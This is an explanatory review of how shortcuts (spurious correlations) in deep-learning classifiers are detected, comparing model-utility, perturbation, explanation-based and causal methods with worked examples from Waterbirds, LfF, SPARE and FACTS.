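# Detecting shortcuts in deep learning: model utility, perturbation, explanation and causal methods compared

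## What a shortcut is and what a detector must find

A shortcut is a feature of the data that a trained model uses to make predictions even though the feature is irrelevant to the intended task. The usual setting is classification, where engineers label examples and adjust a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which features should determine the label, so the network can use any feature that correlates with it. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes pneumonia detectors that often relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Such a detector scores well as long as the tokens correlate with the diagnosis, but can fail at a hospital where they don't.

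A horse named Hans drew crowds in early 20th-century Germany by appearing to do arithmetic. He was reacting to involuntary cues from the people around him, and could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many kinds of model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) lists image classifiers that relied on a photographer's tag, sentiment classifiers that relied on the distribution of stop words, and a model of sheet-metal pressing that predicted product quality from production speed when it should have used the forces on the metal. The survey sorts detection methods into four families, based on a model's training behaviour and performance, changes to its input, explanations of its predictions, and causal knowledge.

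### Features, tasks and correlations

Steinmann and colleagues start with a set F of features, which can be as low-level as one pixel or as high-level as the colour of a wing. A task T maps a set of input features, F_input, to a set of target features, F_target, and the two sets do not overlap. For a classifier of bird photographs, F_input is everything in the picture and F_target is the label. A function c assigns each pair of features a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for stronger correlations. The most common choice for c is the absolute value of Pearson's coefficient, and rank correlations are another option.

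Whoever sets the task chooses which input features a model should use to solve it. This choice is not a mathematical one, and the chosen features form the subset F_relevant. A correlation between a target feature and an input feature outside F_relevant is spurious. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

This definition does not depend on how strong the correlation is, a point on which the surveys disagree. Ye and colleagues require the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, meaning that the same attribute appears with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object to an earlier version of that definition because it excludes correlations with a coefficient of one. Their objection seems right. If every photograph of a waterbird carried a signature and no photograph of a landbird did, the signature would predict the label perfectly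 but still have nothing to do with the kind of bird.

A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset and a task, and anyone who has the features on record can compute it before training a model, whereas a shortcut is a property of one particular model. An experiment in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) shows the difference. For each of five sound classes, they built a training set in which every clip of that class also contained a second sound that the other classes lacked: applause with laughter, dogs with a clock, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. They tested each trained model on clips with and without the second sound. Without it, recall (averaged over the target class and all other clips) fell from 0.943 to 0.868 for applause, from 0.889 to 0.713 for birds,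 from 0.897 to 0.767 for cars and from 0.847 to 0.579 for liquids. For dogs, it went from 0.791 to 0.797, a difference well within chance.

The clock was as strongly associated with its class as the laughter was, but there is no sign that the model used it. With only about 50 clips per class in the test sets, the tests could have missed a slight reliance on clocks. A detector that inspected only the datasets would have flagged five shortcuts, while the tests on the models support four.

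### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard example in this field is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the relevant feature and the background is the spurious one. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a hypothetical model that uses only the background.

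| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The Pearson correlation between background and label is about 0.87 in the training images. It is zero in the test images because the makers split each class in that set evenly between land and water backgrounds.

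The background-only model predicts "landbird" for land backgrounds and "waterbird" for water backgrounds. It correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water), an accuracy of 95.0%. It misclassifies all 240 images in the two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group a model does worst on, is therefore zero. Average accuracy remains high despite this failure because the minority groups are so small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so misclassifying all of them lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

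Real networks fall somewhere between the background-only model and a good classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on test images. When they stopped after one pass through the training data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to those of the background-only model.

A model can have low worst-group accuracy without using a shortcut. A model that labels every image "landbird" ignores the background and would be right on 76.8% of the training images, yet its worst-group accuracy would also be zero. The evidence of a background shortcut is a gap in accuracy between groups that share a label but differ in background. The constant model has no such gap, while the background-only model has the largest one possible.

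### Why a held-out test does not help

Engineers usually check a trained model on held-out data, which are examples from the same collection set aside before training. A random split preserves the collection's correlations in both parts. If Waterbirds had been split at random, about 95% of the held-out birds would have stood on the matching background, and the background-only model would have scored about 95%. On the balanced test set, it gets half the images right (2,897 of 5,794). Sagawa and colleagues could balance the set only because they made the pictures themselves. They weighted the four groups by their training proportions when calculating average accuracy, so their 97.3% estimates what an ordinary held-out test would have shown.

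Training accuracy is no better as a check, because the same ResNet-50 reached 100% on its training images in all four groups.

A same-source test can even favour the worse model. Bolaños and colleagues trained one bird classifier on clips with wind and another on clean clips. The first scored 0.889 on test clips with wind, and the second scored 0.762 on clean test clips. Anyone choosing by held-out score would have taken the first, although it scored only 0.713 on clean clips.

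### Where spurious correlations come from, and how strong they are

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish the distribution of the world, P_gt, from the distorted distribution P that a dataset is drawn from. A correlation that exists in P_gt is world-induced. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water because a bird's build and abilities, which are a confounder in the causal sense, influence both where it lives and what people call it. A sampling-induced correlation exists only in P. In their example, photographers happened to sign the pictures of waterbirds but not those of landbirds. Careless scraping, uneven coverage and differences between measuring devices all produce such correlations by accident. An attacker may also create one on purpose by adding a small coloured patch to some training images so that the patch later triggers a chosen output.

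More careful collection can remove a sampling-induced correlation, and a test set from another source will often break it, because different photographers will have signed different pictures. A world-induced correlation remains even with unbiased sampling, and would probably also appear in a fresh set of natural photographs from another country. Many datasets contain both kinds. The survey classifies Waterbirds as "world", which fits the kind of correlation but not its strength, since the dataset's creators chose the 95% figure.

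The survey also grades shortcuts by strength. A perfect shortcut occurs in every sample of one class and in no other class. A semi-perfect shortcut also occurs in only one class, but in just some of its samples. A soft shortcut occurs in several classes but mostly in one, like the background in Waterbirds. Two labels and a feature that is either present or absent give four groups, and the grades differ in how many of these are empty. A signature on every waterbird picture and no landbird picture leaves two groups empty, so there is no minority group. If only some waterbird pictures carry the signature, one group is empty. In Waterbirds, all four groups have members.

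Many detection methods look for samples in which the usual pairing does not hold, and with a perfect shortcut there are none. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point about repair. Group DRO, the training method for which Sagawa's team built Waterbirds, minimises the loss on the worst group, so it cannot help when a decoy is present in every sample. That case would be especially easy for a person who corrects the model's explanations.

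### Four things a detector may deliver

Researchers use the word "detection" for methods with quite different outputs. Some produce only a warning about the model as a whole, such as a fall in accuracy from 95% on same-source images to 50% on balanced ones. Steinmann and colleagues describe a subtler version, which measures how much information a network's internal representation shares with its input and treats a marked drop in that shared information on data from outside the training distribution as a sign of a shortcut. A warning doesn't identify the shortcut, and it may be false, since a blurrier camera can also lower accuracy.

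Other methods split the samples into those where the shortcut works and those where it does not. An ideal split of the Waterbirds training set would separate the 4,555 images where it works from the 240 where it does not, without anyone having to know that the shortcut is the background. Such a split can be used directly for repair, because group DRO and similar methods need group membership as an input. With the true groups and strong regularisation, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%, compared with 60.0% for standard training. But a method may split the samples by something other than the shortcut. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in Waterbirds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and offers a corrected version of the dataset. A method that sorts images by how hard they are to learn might well put those mislabelled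 birds among the minority samples.

A third possible output is a named feature, such as "water in the background". People can compare the name with their understanding of the task to judge whether the feature belongs in F_relevant, which they cannot do with only a warning or a list of images. Some names are more informative than others. The audio pipeline of Bolaños and colleagues produced "laughter" for the applause classifier but only "continuous sound" for the bird classifier, so someone would have to listen to the clips to identify the sound as wind.

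Finally, a detector may measure how much the model relies on a feature. For the background-only model, swapping every background in the training set would lower accuracy from 95.0% to 5.0%. The recall loss of 0.27 for liquids, against 0.08 for applause, is the same type of measure. Someone has to choose the feature first, or a list of candidates to test, so this output often depends on already having the feature's name. It shows whether the model uses the feature enough to matter, which the name alone does not.

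### Why data alone cannot show which features are relevant

None of these outputs shows that a feature is irrelevant. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone might want to sort birds by habitat. The background would then be relevant and the bird's shape spurious, even though the photographs were the same.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that more data alone does not reveal which feature governs the label. The paper looks for invariant features, which are the direct causes of the label. Their relation to the label stays the same across environments (parts of the data that come from different conditions, such as different hospitals). The paper's example has a label and two features, each with two values. The features can be pictured as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. In the pooled data, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of samples, only the shape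 agrees in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

Two different processes could have produced these numbers. In the first, the shape determines the label with 75% reliability, and the colour then copies the label with 80% reliability in one half of the data and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. Both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases, and the other three figures follow in the same way. In the second, the colour determines the label with 85% reliability, and the shape copies it with 80% reliability in one half and 70% in the other, or 75% overall. This gives the same four figures. The correct answer is "shape" for the first process and "colour" for the second, but no algorithm can tell the two processes apart from the pooled samples, however many there are. The theorem extends this to distributions in general by showing that, for any data one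 choice of invariant features could have generated, a different choice would have generated the same data.

Lin and colleagues also built both versions out of digit images and tested existing methods on data in which the copied feature mostly disagreed with the label. EIIL, which infers the environments itself, scored 67.2% when shape was the correct feature to use and 17.8% when colour was. LfF, which trains a second network with more weight on the examples a biased one gets wrong, scored 21.2% for shape and 74.2% for colour. A method given the true environments did acceptably on both, scoring 66.4% for shape and 84.7% for colour. These are small networks from 2022, but the theorem does not depend on model size, so it also applies to newer networks.

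Knowing the environments helps only if the spurious feature's relation to the label differs between them. In the history where shape governs, the two halves expose the colour because its reliability rises from 80% to 90% while the shape's stays the same. If the colour's reliability were 85% in both halves, the division would reveal nothing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a general version for a linear model with Gaussian noise: if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant features. If the environments differ in enough directions, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data needed.

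A feature can be invariant without being relevant to the task. If waterbirds live near water at every site where anyone takes photographs, the background passes every test of stability, even though the model was not meant to use it. The literature does not define spurious correlations consistently. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a review of 287 papers, found that 44% treated a correlation as spurious because it fails to generalise to new data, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, 28% because it leads to harm and 18% because a human would not use it. Some papers used several of these criteria, and very few used a formal causal definition.

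A detector therefore needs information from outside the samples about which features are relevant. This may come from a person who inspects the output, from environment labels, or from an assumption, such as that networks learn shortcuts earlier than relevant features. Lin and colleagues think such assumptions explain why methods without environment labels succeed on the datasets their developers chose. They ask researchers to state these assumptions openly, which Steinmann and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

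## How surveys sort the detection methods

Steinmann and colleagues sort detectors by methodology, meaning the kind of operation each performs. Model utility methods use a network's training behaviour or performance, mostly on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than relevant features. Perturbation methods alter a feature of the input, or the network's internal encoding of it, and measure how the output or performance changes. Explanation-based methods, often called XAI (explainable AI) methods, compute what a prediction depends on, and a person or a program then judges whether that is a shortcut. Causal methods use assumptions or data about how features and labels arise.

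The survey's table of detectors has 26 entries. Seven of them also appear in its much longer table of repair methods, because many researchers build a detector as the first step of a repair method.

| Family | Subcategories (number of methods) | Total | Also listed as repair methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model utility | Simplicity bias (4), generalised cross-entropy (2), miscellaneous (2) | 8 | 4 |
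| Perturbation | Manual (2), semi-automated (2), fully automated (1) | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation-based | Heatmap clustering (3), disentanglement (5), counterfactuals (2) | 10 | 2 |
| Causal | Interventional data (1), causal inference (2) | 3 | 1 |

### The subcategories

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. SPARE uses it by clustering a network's outputs from early in training, and FACTS uses it by exaggerating the shortcut during training and then clustering the data. SELF compares several heavily restricted models, and a fourth method uses one small network that can only learn easy features. Two methods, including LfF, train a detector with generalised cross-entropy, a loss function that favours easy samples. The two miscellaneous methods are the comparison of shared information described earlier and SCALE-UP, which checks whether predictions stay the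 same when the input values are scaled. SCALE-UP was built to find triggers that attackers plant in training data, but the survey suggests that it could find shortcuts too.

Perturbation methods are grouped as manual, semi-automated or fully automated, depending on how much work people have to do. Both manual methods come from audio research, where an expert picks a change that should not affect the model's prediction, such as slight equalisation of a music recording. Of the two semi-automated methods, Causal VQA edits pictures with a generative network and checks whether a model's answers to questions about them stay consistent, while ShorT alters how a medical model encodes an attribute such as age. The only fully automated method removes one frequency band after another from images.

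Explanation-based methods are the largest family. Heatmap clustering groups attribution heatmaps, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction. A person can then review a few groups instead of every image. Spuriosity Rankings is also in this subcategory, although it shows people heatmaps from specially trained networks and the survey mentions no clustering. Disentanglement methods break explanations or data into parts that an expert can judge one at a time. Counterfactual methods generate altered inputs, such as a chest X-ray changed to look like one with a different COVID-19 status.

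One of the causal methods needs interventional data, which come from deliberately setting a feature and observing what follows. The other two infer causal structure, one from extra labels and a graph of how the data arose, and the other from data from several environments.

These subcategories divide utility methods by training technique, perturbation methods by human labour, XAI methods by type of explanation and causal methods by source of causal knowledge. A reader can therefore use them to compare how much manual work two perturbation methods need, but has to look this up for two explanation methods. The table gives a one-line description of each method and no results, so a family with ten entries has attracted more research than one with three but doesn't necessarily find more shortcuts.

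### The gap the taxonomy filled

Before this survey, someone looking for detection methods had to search under several names, because researchers variously called the same problem shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour or confounders. According to Steinmann and colleagues, the earlier surveys that covered detection were limited to radiology or language, and the general surveys did not cover it.

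*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known general account, has a section on strategies for diagnosing and understanding shortcut learning. But it does not catalogue detection methods, and the general literature lacked such a catalogue.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* appeared as a preprint in December 2024. The publication record of DFKI, the German Research Center for AI, lists no later version, so the four families seem to stand as first proposed. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted network traffic, similarly divides earlier detectors into methods that assume shortcuts are easy to learn, perturbation methods and XAI methods, but leaves out causal methods. It calls all of these detectors "model-dependent", meaning that they work through a model and not on the dataset alone.

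Researchers still have not agreed on terminology. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) aims to bring together communities that work under labels such as distributionally robust optimisation, simplicity bias and Clever Hans. It compares correction methods, so it does not provide the test of detectors that the taxonomy lacks.

### Sorting by stage of the pipeline

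In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sort methods by where an engineer can intervene: data manipulation, representation learning, learning strategy and other methods. This may matter more than how a detector works to an engineer who already knows that a model has a problem. They revised the scheme in September 2025, and the survey appeared in 2026 as *The Clever Hans Mirage*.

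In the revised scheme, data-centric methods change the training data before or during training. Representation learning methods change the training objective or the architecture so that the network learns better features. Post-hoc methods work on an already trained model or in a second round of training. Specialised methods are designed for particular settings such as reinforcement learning.

This arrangement has no separate category for detection. The closest is a post-hoc subcategory called "identification then mitigation", and other detectors are scattered across other categories. The two surveys classify six of the same methods differently.

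| Method | Family in Steinmann and colleagues | Place in Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SPARE | Model utility | Post-hoc: identification then mitigation |
| FACTS | Model utility | Post-hoc: identification then mitigation |
| SELF | Model utility | Post-hoc: finetuning |
| LfF | Model utility | Post-hoc: ensemble learning |
| Causal VQA | Perturbation | Representation learning: causal intervention |
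| Spuriosity Rankings | Explanation-based | Post-hoc: identification then mitigation |

The four utility methods share an assumption about what networks learn easily, but the pipeline scheme splits them across three subcategories. Its "identification then mitigation" group includes both SPARE, which depends on training dynamics, and a method that uses a separate vision-language model's knowledge to identify spurious features. Someone who reads only the pipeline survey would find it hard to see this difference. The surveys disagree most clearly about Causal VQA. Both labels are correct, because editing a picture is a perturbation in terms of the operation and an intervention in causal terms.

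Stages are not always clear-cut either. When Ye and colleagues replaced the "learning strategy" category with "post-hoc", they moved group DRO into the new category with the other methods, although it changes the training loss and does not need an existing biased model to correct.

The two surveys are more alike than they appear in the table, because Steinmann and colleagues also sort by stage when they cover repair. They separate methods that act on the dataset, on the model, and at inference time, when the finished model is in use. Their survey differs mainly in treating detection as a separate task with its own categories.

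### Sorting by what an audit should provide

A hospital that has bought a trained classifier may be unable to change any stage of its training. It needs evidence about the model it has. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, list four properties that a practical audit should have:

1. It needs no annotations of the shortcut, such as predefined concepts, outlines or marked regions.
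2. It gives evidence about the whole dataset, so that nobody has to generalise from a handful of inspected images.
3. It locates the evidence in pixel space, where people can see the regions and compare them with what they know about the subject.
4. It produces quantitative measures that allow statistical tests, and it works with any architecture and any attribution method.

Achara and colleagues then review earlier work against this list. Training methods such as group DRO may reduce reliance on a shortcut, but they don't show which pixels matter or measure what the trained model uses. Attribution methods can locate evidence in an image, but researchers have mostly inspected the maps one at a time, without dataset-level tests. Achara and colleagues credit heatmap clustering with finding shortcuts that nobody had specified beforehand, but fault it for lacking such tests. Comparisons of internal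 representations and tests such as ShorT produce numbers, but they don't map the evidence in the image.

The list is more useful to a buyer than the name of a method family because it describes what the audit will deliver. It also favours shortcuts that have a location in an image. A detector for text or for a factory's sensor readings cannot meet the third requirement as written, and the perturbation method that removes frequency bands would do badly on it even for images, because a frequency band has no location in the picture. The fourth requirement combines good statistics with working across architectures, so a method that produces good statistics for only one architecture would fail it.

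Achara and colleagues judge that OSCAR, the method they propose, meets all four requirements, but they drew up the list to motivate the method. The list leaves out the information OSCAR needs. OSCAR compares the audited model with two others, one trained on data balanced by a sensitive attribute such as sex and one trained to predict that attribute. This requires no outline of the shortcut in the image, but an auditor must first suspect a particular attribute, such as the scanner's manufacturer, and have its value for the training samples.

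Other papers that propose detectors also group earlier methods by output. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) separates methods that find a high-risk subset of examples from audits that use attribution. It argues, citing ShorT, that methods for detecting and quantifying shortcuts give users too little to act on. That criticism is fair for users who want to fix a model, but a measurement may be enough for those who only have to decide whether to use it.

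### Sorting by the origin of the bias

Surveys of language processing have tended to start with the data. Dogra, Verma and colleagues organise *Shortcut Learning Explanations for Deep Natural Language Processing* around dataset biases. Ho and colleagues (2022) do something similar for reading comprehension, in which a system answers questions about a passage.

This approach is appealing because knowing where a shortcut comes from can suggest how to repair the data. In MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words correlate strongly with the "contradiction" label. Once people know this, they can write new sentence pairs that break the pattern, or count negations in the next collection before training a model on it.

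It is less useful for finding a bias that nobody has described. It also doesn't show whether a given model uses the bias, which was the difference between the clock and the laughter in the audio experiment. One origin can also produce very different features. Careless collection might leave a visible tag on some images and a faint trace of the scanner in others. A person looking at heatmaps could recognise the tag at once but never make sense of the trace.

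### Why the family alone is not enough

Steinmann and colleagues find it hard to assess what a method can and cannot do because developers rarely state their assumptions, and they ask for tests in more varied settings. They describe some assumptions themselves when discussing detectors of planted triggers. Some of these detectors need to know the size of the trigger, while others need many clean images or several trained models. Such statements are useful because a user can check each condition before starting.

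A method's family gives only a rough idea of the conditions it needs, because these vary within each family. SPARE, a utility method, tries to separate a majority from a minority within the training images, so it cannot detect a shortcut that has no exceptions, such as a signature on every waterbird picture. The method that compares shared information is also a utility method, but it uses data from outside the training distribution, so it could still raise a warning if the pictures in that data had no signatures. FACTS suits only data with at most one spurious attribute, a limit that does not follow from its family.

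Perturbation methods also differ in what they require and what they can detect. Removing frequency bands doesn't require suspecting a shortcut in advance, but it can only expose one that depends on particular frequencies. ShorT can test an attribute with no simple visual form, but only if someone has named it and recorded its values.

Methods from different families can also share requirements. The causal method that looks for hidden confounders needs data from several environments, and the utility method that compares shared information needs data from a second distribution. A clinic with records from a single site may be unable to use either. Many explanation methods need an expert to judge what the model has used, and manual perturbation needs one to choose a change that should be irrelevant. Steinmann and colleagues warn that people are often reluctant to label or check large numbers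 of samples. The expert time a method needs may therefore determine whether anyone can use it, but only the perturbation subcategories reflect this requirement.

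## Model utility: using how easily a feature is learned

Steinmann and colleagues name two assumptions behind the model utility methods. The first is that shortcuts are easier to learn than the relevant features. The second, which many of these methods need, is that some samples lack the shortcut. If both hold, a network that has learned only the shortcut will classify the majority of samples correctly and misclassify the minority without the shortcut, so its mistakes can be used to tell the two groups apart.

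Nam, Cha and colleagues examined the first assumption in *Learning from Failure* (2020) by swapping the task and the shortcut. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had that digit's own colour. A network trained to name the digit was right on 50.3% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. They then trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut. It scored 99.97%, against 100% without the bias. The correlation was equally strong in both experiments but did harm only in the first. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant when it lowers accuracy and benign when it does not.

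They also tracked the loss, the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction, during training. With a malignant bias, the loss on samples that fit the correlation quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it began to fall. With a benign bias, the two curves were nearly identical. A large network can eventually memorise the exceptions, which closes the gap, so a detector has to use the losses from early in training or keep the network from memorising.

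### A loss function that favours easy samples

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to a sample's label. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a different loss for data in which some labels are wrong:

L = (1 − p^q) / q

Here q is a number above 0 and at most 1. As q approaches 0, L becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The effect on training depends on the gradient, which determines how far each sample moves the network's parameters θ. Differentiating cross-entropy gives −(1/p) · ∂p/∂θ, and differentiating L gives −p^(q−1) · ∂p/∂θ. The second expression is the first multiplied by p^q:

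∂L/∂θ = p^q · ∂CE/∂θ

Each sample therefore moves the parameters in the same direction as before, but with a weight of p^q. Nam and colleagues used q = 0.7, a value they took from Zhang and Sabuncu. A sample with p = 0.9 then has a weight of about 0.93, and one with p = 0.1 has a weight of about 0.20.

With these weights, the hard sample still has a larger gradient than the easy one, but the gap is smaller. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the label's logit has magnitude 1 − p, so the hard sample's gradient is nine times the easy one's. The new loss reduces this ratio to about two. The order reverses only for samples that the network gets badly wrong.

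| Probability p of the label | Pull under cross-entropy (1 − p) | Weight p^0.7 | Pull under generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the network learns the shortcut first, the samples with very low p are the minority samples. They soon have little influence on training, and the network settles on the shortcut.

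### From two losses to a score for each sample

Learning from Failure, or LfF, trains two networks at the same time. The first uses generalised cross-entropy, which makes it biased on purpose. The second uses ordinary cross-entropy but weights each sample by a "relative difficulty" score:

W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_second)

Suppose the biased network gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 for "waterbird" and the second network gives it 0.5. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so W is 0.77. For a waterbird on water, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.8, so the losses are 0.01 and 0.22 and W is 0.04. The second network therefore learns mainly from the pictures that the biased network gets wrong. Nam and colleagues use running averages of the losses to keep W stable.

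Sorting the training samples by W roughly separates the majority from the minority, and it requires no labels for the shortcut. Nam and colleagues mostly judged this split indirectly, by the accuracy of the second network. When 99.5% of the digits had the expected colour, accuracy on unbiased test images rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, accuracy on the faces that break the correlation rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. Group DRO, which used the gender labels, reached 83.4%.

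These results depend on the generalised cross-entropy loss. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the second scored 49.9% on the digits with 99% matching colours, no better than the 50.3% of ordinary training. With generalised cross-entropy, it scored 74.0%. An ordinary network learns part of the real task along with the shortcut, so its mistakes don't reliably identify the minority examples.

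### Clustering the outputs of the first epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a mathematical reason for looking early. They model each input as the sum of a core (relevant) feature, a spurious feature and random noise, and they analyse a two-layer network. In the first training steps, such a network behaves almost like a linear one. The contribution of each feature to the output for a class then grows steadily, at a rate proportional to these quantities:

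- Core feature: (samples in the class) × (squared magnitude of the core feature)
- Spurious feature: (samples in the class with the feature − samples in the other class with it) × (squared magnitude of the spurious feature)

The Waterbirds dataset can illustrate the formula, although photographs are not really sums of two vectors. Its training set has 1,113 waterbirds. Water appears behind 1,057 of them and behind 184 landbirds, a difference of 873. The water feature would therefore outgrow the bird features if its squared magnitude were more than 1,113/873, or about 1.3, times theirs.

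For a waterbird on land, the background pushes the output towards "landbird". The outputs for minority and majority samples therefore diverge, and Yang and colleagues prove that nearly all samples become separable if the majority group is larger than the minority by enough to outweigh the noise. They also describe a second phase, at the end of the nearly linear period, in which the output for majority samples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature if that feature is much less noisy relative to its strength than the core feature.

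SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains a network for one or two epochs (passes through the training data) and then clusters its outputs within each class. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard measure of how compact and distinct they are. It then continues training, drawing examples from small clusters more often. The table gives the worst-group accuracies they report, in per cent. The digits dataset has five classes, and the colour matches the class in 99.5% of images. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car.

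| Training method | Uses true groups in training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| LfF | No | 0.0 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 34.0 |
| SPARE | No | 83.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 75.2 |

LfF does much worse here than in its own paper. Its score of zero on the digits is for the worst group, whereas Nam and colleagues averaged over groups, but LfF's average accuracy here was also only 25.0%.

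The scores depend on both the split and the retraining, so they don't show that SPARE's groups are better than the true ones. To compare the splits more fairly, Yang and colleagues used the same retraining method with each on Waterbirds. Group DRO scored 87.6% with SPARE's groups, 89.9% with the true groups and 83.5% with the groups that EIIL infers, so the errors in SPARE's split lowered the score by about two points. Keeping SPARE's groups but retraining with its own resampling method raised the score from 87.6% to 91.6%.

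On these benchmarks, Yang and colleagues chose the epoch for clustering by checking the clusters against group labels in a validation set. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such labels, so the team also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of natural photographs in nine broad classes with no known shortcut. They inspected the clusters from epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 themselves and found that the network had classified many frogs as insects. A heatmap of the network's evidence highlighted green leaves, which were common in the insect pictures.

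They then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the split. SPARE had found 92.8% of the minority samples, compared with 78.8% to 85.4% for three rival methods, even though they had tuned the rivals with the new labels. Accuracy on the minority frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. That gain may be only three more correct answers, since all the percentages they list for this group would fit a test set of 26 frogs. The discovery itself is more persuasive, although a person had to use a heatmap to identify the cluster's feature as "green leaf".

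### Restricting what the network can learn

A detector can also prevent the network from learning anything but the shortcut. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) does this with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that forces a network towards simple solutions. The method trains networks with several penalty strengths and keeps the strength at which the probability of the correct label varies most within each class.

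Waterbirds shows why this works. About 5% of the waterbirds are on land. If a network gives a probability of 1 to every waterbird on water and 0 to every waterbird on land, the variance of its predicted probabilities within the class is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. The variance is zero if the network has memorised every bird, or if it is penalised so heavily that it gives every picture the same probability. The variance therefore tends to peak where the network follows the background.

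FACTS then divides each class into slices, or groups of related images. It does this by fitting a statistical mixture model to the biased network's predictions and to embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The predictions separate the minority from the majority, while the embeddings keep images with similar content together. A person then views the top images from the slices with the lowest accuracy.

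This second step can separate several minorities in the same class, such as dogs on rock and dogs in water when most dogs are on grass. Yenamandra and colleagues tested it on NICO++, a set of natural photographs that they arranged into six classes and six contexts, with 30 minority slices. They measured precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked images in a proposed slice that belong to the minority slice. Across their tests, FACTS beat earlier methods by up to 35 percentage points. Precision at 10 measures detection directly, unlike most of the worst-group figures above. FACTS is limited to one spurious attribute per sample, and UrbanCars would violate that limit.

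Using a smaller network has a similar effect to adding a penalty. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev and colleagues, 2021) trains a low-capacity network first, then trains a larger one with less weight on the images the small network learned to classify well. To test whether these image weights reveal the shortcut, Dagaev and colleagues used them alone to classify images by whether they contained a planted shortcut. Image weights from the small network separated the two groups much better than those from a large network, because the large network also learns to classify regular images well and so reduces their weight too.

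The small network must therefore be too weak to learn the real task but strong enough to learn the shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues predict less benefit on pairs of classes that the small network can already tell apart using legitimate features. An engineer who doesn't know what the shortcut is has no direct way to check whether the small network is the right size.

SELF, by LaBonte and colleagues, uses several models under strong restrictions such as early stopping and dropout, which switches off random units during training. It selects samples on which the models disagree. If some models rely more on the shortcut than others, their predictions should differ most on the minority samples. Steinmann and colleagues instead describe SELF as selecting the samples that all the models classify correctly. Under the assumptions of this family of methods, however, most of those samples would contain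 the shortcut.

### Signals from a trained network

Unlike some other utility methods, Adnan and colleagues' comparison of shared information, described earlier, doesn't need a split of the training samples. They compute the shared information, known as mutual information, for an infinitely wide network. A formula called the neural tangent kernel describes such a network's behaviour exactly.

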